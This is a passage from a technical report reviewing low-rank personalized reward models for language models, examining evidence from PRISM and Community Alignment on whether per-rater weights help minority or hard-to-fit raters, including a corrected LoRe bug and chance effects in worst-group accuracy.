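| Chakraborty and colleagues, single reward | Two groups | One |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Two groups | At least two |

Among these models, only the one with a single reward function has too few functions for its raters. In Chakraborty and colleagues' IMDb experiment, a language model trained on that function wrote positive reviews, as the majority wanted, and ignored the minority's preference for conciseness. The same problem affects every shared model in these studies, including the one that was right about user 8 only 35% of the time. But these models have no personal weights, so they show the harm from not personalizing rather than from a small K.

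The other results concern imbalance, or how training treats preferences that are rare or that conflict with most of the data. P-RLHF and PAFO feed information about the rater into a neural network that can combine it with the text in complicated ways, so their errors for minority raters don't come from a fixed limit of K functions. Adding functions to a low-rank model wouldn't necessarily prevent similar errors.

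Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, a true mixture of shared functions, on raters simulated by language models. It outperformed a standard reward model with only five comparisons from a new rater. That result is an average, so raters with rare preferences may not have gained as much. Eldagla and colleagues did vary K in a simulation with 60 raters, but they tested whether a model can recover opposing preferences, not what happens to a small group.

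Personal-LLM would allow a direct test, because its raters need at most ten functions. A researcher could assign the same number of raters to each of the ten reward models, fit a low-rank model with K from one to ten, and record the accuracy for each group. With equal groups and ample data, a poor fit for any group at a low K would be due to the limit on functions. Keeping K at ten and shrinking one group would then measure the effect of group size alone.

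## Tests on human raters: can individual differences be recovered?

If a low-rank model recovers differences between real people, its rater weights should help it predict new choices better than a single reward function fitted to everyone. A careful comparison on two datasets that record who made each choice found no such improvement. But this result is an average over raters, so it could easily miss a gain for a small group.

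### Two datasets of human choices

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English-speaking participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Each participant had about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on their own values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each response on a slider. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn. The two responses in each pair were more alike than the opening responses, and participants gave them closer scores.

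*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its raters choose the best of four responses, both to prompts supplied by the researchers and to their own.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Total comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
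| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

People in these datasets disagree. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, but some happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even when the question was the same. Predicting a rater's choice on such a question from their choices on other topics is harder than showing that raters disagree.

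### Preferences that the responses can't reveal

A dataset contains no information about a preference if the responses being compared never differ in the relevant way. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a choice depends on the rater's reward direction b only through Δᵀb, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' embeddings. Suppose every Δ is perpendicular to the family-duty direction a. Then a rater with direction b and a rater with direction b + 5a would make every recorded choice with the same probability, so no method can tell them apart.

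Small differences in duty are nearly as uninformative. The information one comparison gives about a rater's weight on duty is P(1 − P) times the squared difference in duty, where P is the probability of the choice. Since P(1 − P) is at most 1/4, fifteen comparisons with a typical difference of 1 leave a standard error of at least 0.52, even if everything else about the rater is known. If the typical difference is 0.1, the standard error is at least 5.2, which is twice the strength of the strong preference for duty in the earlier example.

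Zhang and colleagues show that this problem affects real datasets. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found wide differences on two dimensions from research on global values: traditional versus secular, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. Language models mostly gave secular and self-expressive responses. Among sets of four independent responses from a model to an everyday prompt, only 15% contained a traditional response and 30% contained one that stressed security.

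They then tested whether models could learn a strong preference from PRISM's prompts. A language model acted as a rater that always favoured one value, and other models were fine-tuned on its choices. With PRISM's original responses, which come from 21 models, fine-tuning barely shifted the models towards the chosen value, and they beat the untuned versions only about as often as chance. When a single model wrote four deliberately diverse responses to each prompt, the win rate rose to about 70–90%.

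Community Alignment uses this remedy in the opening turn, where three of the four responses are written together to represent diverse values, so it should reveal more about individual values than PRISM does. The remedy is incomplete, though, because only 60% of such sets of four contained a traditional response in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### LoRe's results and their correction

LoRe appeared to show a large benefit from rater weights. Bose and colleagues divided 1,286 PRISM raters into two equal groups. They learned the shared functions from one group and fitted only the weights for the other, using about four examples per rater. LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a single Bradley–Terry reward function. In a smaller test on 40 people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries, LoRe scored 66.5% and the single function 63.7%, with 150 training examples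 per rater.

Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released data-preparation code, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. Rejected responses therefore reached the embedding model with brackets and quotation marks around them, so LoRe could identify them by their punctuation. The test data had the same formatting difference, and held-out accuracy was about 98%. When chosen and rejected responses were formatted identically, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the existing reward model that supplied the embeddings.

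A second error was in the optional penalty, which is meant to pull the shared functions towards the existing model's reward direction. The code extracted a column from one of the model's internal layers instead of that direction.

The correction doesn't fully explain the published results. Punctuation would help a model without rater weights just as much, yet the single function scored only 62.5% in Bose and colleagues' table. Eldagla and colleagues say, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that the preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies. They don't reconstruct the 71.0%. They also didn't repeat the Reddit test, so its smaller gain remains uncertain, but the PRISM result is no longer good evidence that rater weights help.

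### Removing the personal terms

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to measure what rater weights contribute. They fit a common part w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u for each rater, then measure held-out accuracy before and after setting every δ_u to zero. They penalize the sizes of w̄ and the δ_u separately, so that the fit can restrain the personal deviations without weakening the common part.

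The main test used 200 raters from Community Alignment with at least 50 usable comparisons each in English. The median rater had 225, because choosing one of four responses yields several pairs. The test covered 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 shared functions, with five random seeds for each. The full model was right on about 67% of held-out comparisons, compared with 64% for the existing reward model and about 61% for the corrected LoRe. LoRe had largely memorized its training data, on which it scored 99.5%.

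Removing all the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 held-out comparisons. The paper also reports this negative figure as the terms' contribution, so it is unclear whether removing them slightly lowered or raised accuracy. The model's entire advantage over the existing reward model came from the population direction.

Removing the penalty on personal deviations entirely also produced no gain, so the penalty does not seem to have suppressed real personal differences, even though the chosen setting made it 1,000 times as large as the penalty on the population direction. In the initial tuning, settings from 0.001 to 10 changed validation accuracy by only about 0.001. Scarce data did not explain the result either, since there was no gain for the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

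In a test of 1,029 PRISM raters, a rater's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than another rater's direction did. The population direction alone scored 63.3%, compared with 59.0% for the existing reward model.

### Adapting to new raters

The case for a shared basis is strongest for new raters with little data. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 raters from Community Alignment, froze V and w̄, and learned only the personal deviation for each of 60 other raters.

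| Comparisons from each new rater | Population direction only | With a personal deviation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never helped on average. Barreto and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this when raters largely agree. Distinguishing between raters then doesn't reduce the lowest achievable error, but a model that does so generally needs more data to reach the same error.

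This test may also have been unfavourable to unusual raters. Raters' weights determine how their comparisons change V, so if the penalty keeps every personal deviation near zero, V captures little beyond the population direction. The frozen basis would then contain few directions useful for representing a new rater's deviation. The run without a penalty avoids this problem, but it covered only raters who were already in the training data.

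### Controls with planted preferences

The null result could also mean that the method can't detect personal differences that exist, so Eldagla and colleagues planted known preferences in two datasets.

The first control had 60 simulated raters. Each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and all judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. A single direction fitted to everyone scored 52%, while a direction fitted to each rater scored 91%. A rater's own direction beat another rater's by 40 points on average over four seeds. With one shared function, as described earlier, signed weights reached 89% and LoRe's non-negative weights only 51%.

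With one function (K = 1), a rater whose total weight is negative gets the reverse of every population prediction. This happened in only 13 of 1,000 individual fits to real raters in Community Alignment. Few of the raters fitted, if any, made choices that looked like the opposite of the majority's.

The second control used PRISM's own embeddings. The researchers picked a direction and, in each difference between the embeddings of a chosen and a rejected response, replaced the existing preference along that direction with an artificial one. One group of raters favoured the direction and another opposed it. With 15 comparisons per rater, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it, so this amount of data is enough to recover a strong preference of this kind.

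The planted signal was much stronger than a typical real preference would produce. At the lowest non-zero setting, the added difference was half as long as a typical difference between two PRISM responses. In 4,096 dimensions, the part of a difference along a random direction is typically 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length. The planted difference was therefore about 32 times as large as that part, which gives roughly 1,000 times as much information per comparison when the preference is weak. The control supplied the kind of variation in responses that Zhang and colleagues found to be missing.

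Neither control planted a preference in only a small group of raters. In the PRISM control, every rater had a strong preference for or against the same direction, which a single function with signed weights can represent. The 60 simulated raters each had their own mixture of ten concepts, but no concept mattered to only a few of them. A more relevant control would plant a preference in 3% of PRISM's raters, about 30 people, and leave everyone else's data unchanged. The researchers could then check whether the shared basis included that direction and whether predictions improved for those 30.

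### What the null result could miss

If a share p of raters gains g percentage points from the personal terms and nobody else is affected, average accuracy rises by p × g. A gain of 10 points for 3% of raters therefore raises the average by only 0.3 points, or 0.003. The reported standard deviation in the main test was 0.0019, so this increase is within two standard deviations (0.0038) of zero. The table uses 0.0038 as a rough limit on what the test could detect, and assumes that every rater has the same number of held-out comparisons.

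| Share of raters who gain | Raters out of 200 | Smallest gain the average would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 38 points |
| 3% | 6 | 13 points |
| 5% | 10 | 8 points |
| 10% | 20 | 4 points |
| 100% | 200 | 0.4 points |

The last row shows that, with this embedding and these raters, personal terms don't bring a broad improvement of even half a point. The other rows show that the experiment provides little evidence about small groups. Those rows are also somewhat optimistic, because the spread measures how much accuracy varied between fits to the same 200 people, and a different sample might contain more or fewer unusual raters. A random sample of 200 would have a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

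Gains and losses can also cancel out. If personal terms raise accuracy by 10 points for 3% of raters but fit noise for the other 97%, lowering their accuracy by 0.3 points, average accuracy barely changes. The results for new raters suggest that losses of this size are realistic.

Looking at raters one by one would help only partly, because each has about 45 held-out comparisons in the Community Alignment test, which gives an individual's accuracy a standard error of about 7 points. Pooling six raters lowers it to about 3 points, but researchers would have to know in advance which six to pool. Looking beyond the average is still worthwhile because *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that models of individual annotators predict people with popular opinions better.

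The design also limits the result because personal deviations can't take a rater outside the shared subspace. If V leaves out family duty, one would expect a null result for a rater who cares about it, however strong their preference.

Every fit also used the same frozen embedding, taken from a reward model with a single scoring function. Such a model can score responses well without separating qualities that usually occur together. When Eldagla and colleagues measured directions for named concepts in this embedding, "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, meaning they were nearly the same direction, so a rater who cares about one but not the other would be hard to represent.

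Another of their checks shows how unevenly real comparisons are spread across the embedding space. They divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The two directions were 68° apart, so they would agree on only 62% of pairs if comparisons pointed equally in all directions. But the scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.92, which for normally distributed scores means agreement on about 88% of pairs. Most of the difference between the directions evidently lay in parts of the space where responses hardly vary. Individual differences in those parts would be equally hard to detect in this dataset, though they could matter for other responses.

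Finally, accuracy depends only on which response the model picks. A personal term that correctly lowered the predicted probability of a rater's choice from 90% to 60% would improve the model's estimate of that rater without changing accuracy.

### Evidence that personalization works

PReF provides the most direct evidence with human participants. Shenfeld and colleagues showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two responses to every prompt. They used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights. On the other 15 prompts, the volunteers chose between a standard response from GPT-4o and a version personalized with those weights, without being told that the test had changed. They preferred the personalized version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

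The volunteers liked the personalized responses, but the experiment doesn't show that the responses had to be tailored to each volunteer. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't compare them with responses tailored to another volunteer's weights or to the average weights. If most volunteers preferred more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, a single reward function fitted to all of them might have done as well. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether individual tailoring matters by comparing a rater's own direction with somebody else's, and on their data the difference was about zero.

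The confidence interval is also about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give. This suggests that the win rate varied considerably between volunteers, so some may have been better off with the standard responses.

PReF's results on PRISM were stronger. After ten answers from a new rater, its responses beat non-personalized ones 80% of the time, compared with 62% for responses based on instructions the participants had written. But language models simulating PRISM's participants supplied the added training judgments and picked the winners. The results therefore show that PReF can recover the preferences of artificial raters, which tend to be more consistent than people.

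In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) build decomposed reward models from 550,000 comparisons, without using any information about who made them. They subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and apply PCA to these differences. The resulting directions become the shared functions, and a few examples determine how to weight them.

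This method avoids one of the problems for small groups. The PCA in the theory section ranked directions by how many raters cared about them and how strongly. Here, the ranking depends mainly on how much the responses differ along each direction, so a direction can enter the basis even if only a few raters care about it. But the method can leave out a direction that matters a lot to many raters if responses rarely differ along it.

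Luo and colleagues tested the method on attributes such as humour and scientific rigour, not on individual people. With five examples of each attribute and 100 reward functions, average accuracy rose from 71% for a single reward function to 90% on a small embedding model, and from 84% to 93% on a larger one. On the small model, 100 random directions reached 85%, so much of the gain didn't depend on PCA. The experiment shows that a few consistent examples can identify a preference if the basis is large enough, but not that real raters supply examples that consistent.

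### Comparisons with a single reward function

Several recent results indicate how well a model can do on PRISM without personalization. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model fitted to everyone's choices and tested on 278 new raters. In *P-GenRM* (2026), the non-personalized baselines reach 63.3% with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion. Eldagla and colleagues' population direction reaches a similar 63.3%, although the studies divide the data differently.

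There may still be considerable room for improvement. If PRISM's raters are about as consistent as the ten people in the retest described earlier, a perfect model would reach about 80%. Individual values could explain part of the gap between 64% and 80%, but so could qualities that everyone appreciates and current reward models fail to detect.

Lee and colleagues report that their method beat a single Bradley–Terry model, LoRe and PReF on PRISM, the Reddit summaries and Personal-LLM. Unlike Eldagla and colleagues' method, it trains the underlying language model along with the shared functions, so the embedding can adapt to what distinguishes raters, and it infers a new rater's weights from the text of their earlier choices. These differences could matter, and the result suggests that the null finding may not hold for every kind of model. But the result is also an average, so it doesn't show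 whether raters with rare preferences benefited.

### How many functions to use

Studies that vary the rank give very different answers, depending mainly on where the preferences come from.

| Study | Source of the preferences | Effect of adding functions |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Named attributes | Accuracy rises up to about 100 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | PRISM with simulated judgments | Little gain beyond 6 |
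| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 simulated raters | Little gain beyond 4 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Human raters, Community Alignment | No gain from 1 to 20 |

For some attributes, the most useful single direction came late in Luo and colleagues' list. On the small embedding model, it was the 33rd for reasoning and the 35th for scientific rigour, so a basis of the first eight would have omitted both. But a larger basis needs more examples to weight its directions reliably. With only three examples per attribute, a smaller basis sometimes worked better.

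Eldagla and colleagues' simulated raters had preferences on ten concepts, but average accuracy levelled off at four functions. Some of the concepts overlap in the embedding, so four functions can capture much of the difference between raters. This plateau in the average doesn't prove that four functions serve all 60 raters equally well.

If personal deviations are close to zero, every rater's direction is close to V w̄, which is a single direction whether V has one column or twenty. Additional functions then have almost no effect on predictions, so the result for human raters could be flat even if one function is not enough. The corrected LoRe has no restraint keeping its personal weights near w̄. It nearly matched the existing reward model with one function but was about 3 points below it with five or more, because it used the extra functions to memorize the training comparisons.

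## Tests on human raters: who is fitted worst?

A model with good average accuracy can still fail some raters badly. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the tenth of PRISM raters its model predicted least accurately, the model picked the preferred response only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But each rater supplied only a few test comparisons, so chance alone could produce a figure this low.

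### Meta Reward Modeling

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) gives each rater a weighted mixture of two shared reward functions. In the example included with the published code (ModalityDance, *One Adapts to Any*, 2026), both functions are linear in a fixed embedding, as in LoRe.

The new part is how MRM finds a rater's weights. Every rater starts from the same weights, w₀, and a single gradient step on their own comparisons then adjusts them. Training looks for a starting point from which one step is enough:

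1. Divide each rater's training comparisons into a small set (10%) and a large set (90%).
2. Start from w₀ and take one step that improves predictions on the small set.
3. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on the large set.
4. Change w₀ and the shared functions to reduce that loss.

Step 4 gives more weight to raters who are hard to fit. It multiplies a rater's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ). The threshold τ separates the harder half of the raters from the easier half, and γ = 0.5 sets how sharply the multiplier rises with the loss. Training handles two raters at a time. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40, so the harder rater's loss gets about 1.5 times as much weight.

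A rater's loss can be high because their preferences are unusual or because their choices are inconsistent. A model that predicts 50% on every comparison has a loss of 0.69 for any rater. No model could lower that for a rater who chooses at random, but a perfect model would lower it to 0.50 for one who picks their preferred response 80% of the time. MRM gives both raters the same extra weight, and Cai and colleagues describe the hard-to-fit raters as people with "unique or inconsistent feedback".

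One of their tuning experiments is consistent with this concern. When they trained on eight raters at a time, emphasizing only the hardest 10% gave lower accuracy than emphasizing the hardest 20% or 50%, even for the hardest raters. They attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that some of the hardest raters' choices contain little that a model could learn.

Lee and colleagues do roughly the opposite. Their method estimates how uncertain each rater's weights are and reduces the effect on the model of comparisons from raters whose weights are more uncertain. Having few comparisons or widely varied choices raises this uncertainty, so the method could reduce the influence of a rater with an unusual preference.

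On average, MRM was right on 64.9% of PRISM comparisons, and a single reward function for everybody on 64.4%. With embeddings from a newer reward model, MRM reached 65.3%. Without the reweighting, MRM's results for seen raters, whose data trained the shared functions, were slightly lower:

| Seen raters | With reweighting | Without reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 37.9 ± 1.3 | 37.5 ± 1.3 |
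| Lowest 20% | 43.4 ± 0.9 | 43.0 ± 0.9 |
| Lowest 50% | 52.8 ± 0.6 | 52.5 ± 0.6 |
| All | 64.8 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 0.5 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over 20 random splits of the data. Every gain is smaller than this spread, including the 0.7 points gained by the lowest tenth of new raters, where the spread is 0.8 to 0.9. Averaging over 20 splits gives a more precise comparison than using one, but all the splits reuse the same 1,287 people. Average accuracy rose by 0.3 points for seen raters and 0.4 for new ones, so reweighting helped the worst-fitted raters little more than it helped everyone.

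### How much of the low accuracy could be chance

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 65% for every rater, and each rater has ten test comparisons. By chance, the model will still predict four or fewer comparisons correctly for about 9% of raters. The lowest-scoring tenth will therefore consist mostly of these unlucky raters, and their average accuracy will look very low even though the model's true accuracy is the same for them as for everyone else.

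The calculations below are original to this report. They compare the published results with three invented populations, each with an average true accuracy of 65%.

| | Lowest 10% | Lowest 20% | Lowest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRM, seen raters | 37.9% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Ten comparisons each, no real differences | 37.4% | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| Fifteen comparisons each, no real differences | 42.8% | 47.6% | 55.3% |
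| Fifteen comparisons each, real differences | 37.6% | 43.4% | 53.0% |

In the last row, true accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. This population matches MRM's results to within about half a point, but so does the one with ten comparisons per rater and no differences in true accuracy. Whether MRM's results reflect real differences between raters therefore depends on how many test comparisons each rater had.

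Cai and colleagues report the size of the PRISM data in conversations rather than comparisons. Raters had six conversations on average, and half of each rater's data went into the test set. PRISM contains 27,172 comparisons in 8,011 conversations, or 3.4 per conversation, so three test conversations would contain about ten comparisons if each turn gives one. The opening turn has up to four responses, and pairing the winner with each of the others would produce more. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 test comparisons per PRISM rater, though their split may differ from MRM's.

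Bose and colleagues, whose setup MRM follows, count only 3.84 training examples per seen rater. If these were single comparisons and the test sets were equally small, chance alone would pull the lowest tenth of raters down to about 21%, and real differences between raters would pull them lower. MRM's lowest tenth scores 37.9%, which rules this out, so an "example" probably means a whole conversation. Each rater therefore likely has 10 to 15 comparisons, but the exact number is unknown.

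A rater's comparisons come in groups from the same conversation, so even 15 may provide less information than 15 independent ones would. If the model incorrectly predicts what someone wants from a conversation about immigration, it may be wrong on several turns in a row. With a correlation of 0.125 between errors in the same conversation, 15 comparisons from three conversations would be as noisy as ten independent ones.

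Even if the differences are real, they are much smaller than the published results suggest. In the population with a standard deviation of 9 points, the tenth of raters with the lowest true accuracy average about 49%, not 38%. The model would do no better than guessing for these raters, but it wouldn't consistently predict the opposite of what they prefer.

The same reasoning explains most of reweighting's apparent benefit. The next table shows the results with one part of MRM removed at a time, along with the results expected by chance if all raters had the same accuracy and ten comparisons each.

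| Version of MRM | Average, seen raters | Lowest 10%, reported | Lowest 10%, chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.8% | 37.9% | 37.0% |
| No reweighting | 64.5% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| One network instead of a mixture | 63.8% | 37.1% | 36.2% |
| No meta-learning | 63.1% | 35.9% | 35.7% |

Raising everyone's accuracy by 0.3 points would by itself raise the lowest tenth's accuracy by 0.4 points, the same as the gain from reweighting. For new raters, chance would account for about 0.6 of the 0.7 points gained.

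Unequal amounts of data make the problem worse. If a model's true accuracy for a rater is 65%, its measured accuracy has a 24% chance of being 40% or lower with five test comparisons, and a 2% chance with 20. Raters with few comparisons are therefore likely to appear among the worst fitted for that reason alone.

This may have distorted one comparison between methods. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents a method that writes a description of each rater and gives it to a language model that predicts their choices. Cai and colleagues found that it did worse than every other method for the hardest raters, although it matched the average accuracy of a single reward function. But the method is slow, so they tested it on only a quarter of each rater's comparisons. If every rater had a true accuracy of 64% and was tested on three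 comparisons, the lowest tenth would average about 18% by chance.

Cai and colleagues also tested 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. These raters had about 1,900 test comparisons each, so chance moves an individual's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Accuracy was again noticeably lower for the tenth of raters who were hardest to fit, and chance can explain little of that drop. But that tenth is only four people, and they may have been inconsistent.

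Researchers could settle the question on PRISM by selecting the worst-fitted raters with one set of comparisons and measuring the model's accuracy for them on a second set, taken from different conversations. For example, they could select the lowest tenth using seven comparisons per rater and test the model on eight more. For the selected raters, the model's accuracy on the second set would be about 65% if there are no real differences between raters, and about 58% if true accuracy varies by 9 points. The lowest tenth of 1,287 raters would supply about 1,000 comparisons in the second set, and the resulting standard error of 1.5 points is small enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

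### Accuracy by demographic group

PRISM records raters' age, gender, region, education, political orientation and other traits. But no published study appears to report a low-rank reward model's error by country, age, gender, ethnicity, religion or politics, so the available evidence is indirect.

*PEBS* compares the scores that 1,394 PRISM raters gave on a 100-point scale with the scores from a single reward model. It fits each rater an offset, which is higher for people who give high scores in general, and a slope, which is higher for people whose scores rise steeply when the model's scores do. It then tests whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicts either number. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. If there were equal numbers of men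 and women, this would correspond to a difference of about 3 points on the scale.

Slopes matter more than offsets here, because an offset raises both scores equally and so doesn't affect which response a rater prefers. A rater whose preferences are unrelated to the shared reward model has a slope near zero, whether those preferences are unusual or inconsistent. If the model fitted one political group much worse than another, their slopes should differ, but the analysis found no reliable difference. This is weak evidence against large gaps between broad groups, because slopes also depend on how people use the scale, and categories as wide as region can hide differences between countries.

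After *PEBS* moved each rater's estimated slope towards the average, only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, meaning that their scores tended to fall as the model's scores rose. This adjustment makes negative slopes less likely, but the result is still consistent with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that very few real raters have preferences opposite to the majority's.

*PEBS* also illustrates a cost of borrowing information from other raters. Moving each rater's estimates towards the average reduced prediction error for 72% of raters but increased it for 28%. Raters with few ratings move the most. If those raters come disproportionately from underrepresented populations, the method would suppress more of what distinguishes them, and *PEBS* recommends a separate check on minority raters where this matters. (Some of the 28% were probably just unlucky, for the reasons above.)

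Other studies do find gaps between groups, but not between groups of raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tests a reward model on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The model gave the correct answer the highest score for 55% of questions about Italians but only 33% of questions about Asians. The differences across all groups were statistically significant. These are groups mentioned in the questions, so the result doesn't show whether the model predicts Asian raters' choices less accurately.

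*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) is closer in one respect, because it compares predictions with people's own answers. In the United States, a language model predicted survey answers more accurately for people on the political left and less accurately for people with low incomes. Age, gender and religion alone made no significant difference. In one version of the analysis, accuracy was lower for non-white women. Separate averages by race and by gender could miss this gap. But this model predicted answers from people's traits, whereas a low-rank reward model learns from their earlier choices, so it may not have the same gaps.

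PRISM is large enough to measure such gaps for broad groups. With ten test comparisons per rater, the measured accuracy for a group of 100 raters would be within about 3 points of the true value, at 95% confidence. PRISM's 1,500 raters come from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and for a group of that size the margin would be about 7 points. Real differences between raters within a group would widen both margins.

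A gap in accuracy between groups could also arise because their members wrote different prompts. If religious raters asked more questions about morality, and the responses to those questions were harder to tell apart, the model would be less accurate for those raters even if it represented their values perfectly. Comparing groups on the same prompts, as Community Alignment allows, would avoid this problem.

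### Telling an unusual rater from an inconsistent one

Three kinds of test can help separate raters whose preference the model lacks from raters with no stable preference, but all of them need several answers from the same person, which some benchmarks don't include. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 test cases in which two responses are about equally good but only one meets a particular person's requirements. The best model chose correctly at most 76% of the time in any subject area. But the benchmark has only one question per person, so it can't show who gets the worst predictions or whether those people are consistent.

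**Repeated questions.** Random raters repeat an answer 50% of the time, and raters who pick their preferred response 80% of the time repeat it 68% of the time. Classifying one rater takes many repeats, but a group needs only a few per rater. The lowest tenth of MRM's seen raters is about 64 people. If each repeated five comparisons, the group's self-agreement would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, enough to distinguish 50% from 68%. The repeats should reverse the order of the two responses, since someone who always picks the one on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

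**Split-half agreement.** If no one can go back to the raters, a researcher can divide each person's existing comparisons into two halves, fit the rater weights to each half and compare the results. Subtracting the population direction first is important. Eldagla and colleagues found that raters' fitted directions were quite stable when they changed the split between training and test data, with an average cosine of 0.86. But the individual directions hardly differed from the population direction, which had the same cosine, so the stability came from what the raters had in common.

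After this subtraction, the test can detect real variation in a population even when it can't classify individuals. Suppose raters' weights on some preference vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, responses typically differ by 1 on it, and each half contains seven comparisons. The noise in each estimate has a variance of at least 4/7, or 0.57, so the correlation between halves is at most 0.25/(0.25 + 0.57) = 0.30. With 1,000 raters, chance correlations are typically around 0.03, so this variation would be easy to see. A rare preference would be hard to see, because if 1% of raters hold it with strength 1, its variance is 0.01 and the correlation is below 0.02.

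**Predicting new choices from the residual.** The strongest test checks whether the model's mistakes about a rater follow a pattern. After fitting the low-rank model, a researcher would freeze it and fit an additional reward direction to the rater's choices that it got wrong or predicted with little confidence. This direction must be allowed to lie outside the shared subspace. If it improves predictions in the rater's other conversations, and a direction fitted to another rater doesn't, the original model missed a real preference. If the rater chose at random, neither direction would help.

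Eldagla and colleagues' comparison between a rater's own direction and another rater's has the same logic but stays inside the shared subspace.

One person's comparisons are too few to fit such a direction. Pooling the comparisons of the worst-fitted raters would give several hundred, and a researcher could train a specialist model on them, as Zhao and colleagues did for simulated minorities. If that model predicted new comparisons from the same people better, it would show that at least some of them share a preference. A failure would be harder to interpret, because each person might care about something different, or the embedding might not record what they care about.

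None of these tests proves that a stable pattern reflects values. *PEBS* found that raters' scoring habits carried over to their later ratings, and that accounting for these habits reduced prediction error on those ratings by 7.6%. Most of the benefit came from offsets, which don't affect which response a person prefers.

### Whether filters remove dissenters

Developers often exclude raters who seem careless. Such a filter can remove careless raters, dissenters or both, depending on how it measures care.

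Suppose that 900 of 1,000 raters have ordinary preferences and agree with the majority's choice on 75% of comparisons. Another 50 have an unusual preference and agree on 55%, and the remaining 50 choose at random and agree on 50%. One filter gives every rater 20 comparisons and removes those who agree with the majority on 10 or fewer. A second filter repeats 20 comparisons and removes raters who give the same answer both times on 11 or fewer. Suppose also that ordinary and unusual raters both repeat their answers 77% of the time, as in the earlier example.

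| Raters | Removed for disagreeing with the majority | Removed for contradicting themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 2% |
| Unusual | 41% | 2% |
| Random | 59% | 75% |

The first filter removes about 62 people, 20 of whom have the unusual preference. This lowers the preference's share of the remaining raters from 5% to about 3%, which makes it harder for a low-rank model to learn. The second filter removes more of the random raters and almost none of the dissenters, but it requires 20 extra answers per person, more than many PRISM raters gave in total. Questions with an objectively correct answer, such as which response contains the requested word, take less effort and also don't penalize unusual values. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses a filter based on agreement.

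These percentages come from invented raters. It is unclear how often quality filters remove people with rare but stable preferences from real preference data. Measuring this would require the excluded raters' answers to repeated questions, which public datasets rarely include.

The studies of low-rank models mostly filter their data for other reasons, but their filters could also affect minorities. Cai and colleagues, like Bose and colleagues, exclude PRISM raters with fewer than six conversations. If people who dislike the chatbots' responses tend to stop early, this removes some of the most dissatisfied raters. Eldagla and colleagues keep only the English comparisons in Community Alignment. This probably removes most raters from France, Italy and Brazil, so the study's finding that personal terms don't improve predictions may not apply to differences between countries.

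*SynthesizeMe!* filters individual comparisons to find questions on which people's preferences differ. It drops pairs to which the rater gave nearly equal scores, then keeps only pairs on which five language models disagree strongly about the better response. But if all five models prefer one response and a rater prefers the other, the comparison will probably be dropped. The rater may have made a mistake, or may hold a view that none of the five models represents.

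## Evidence from recommender systems and Community Notes

Recommender systems have used low-rank models for much longer than reward models have, and with more data per person. Sharma and Karypis (2019), in *Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail*, use a MovieLens dataset with an average of 92 rated films per user, whereas the median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons. Recommender research therefore shows how low-rank models treat people with unusual tastes when data are less scarce.

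### Matrix factorization

A recommender starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each item and mostly empty cells. Matrix factorization gives user u a list of K numbers, p_u, and item i another list of K numbers, q_i. The predicted rating is their product:

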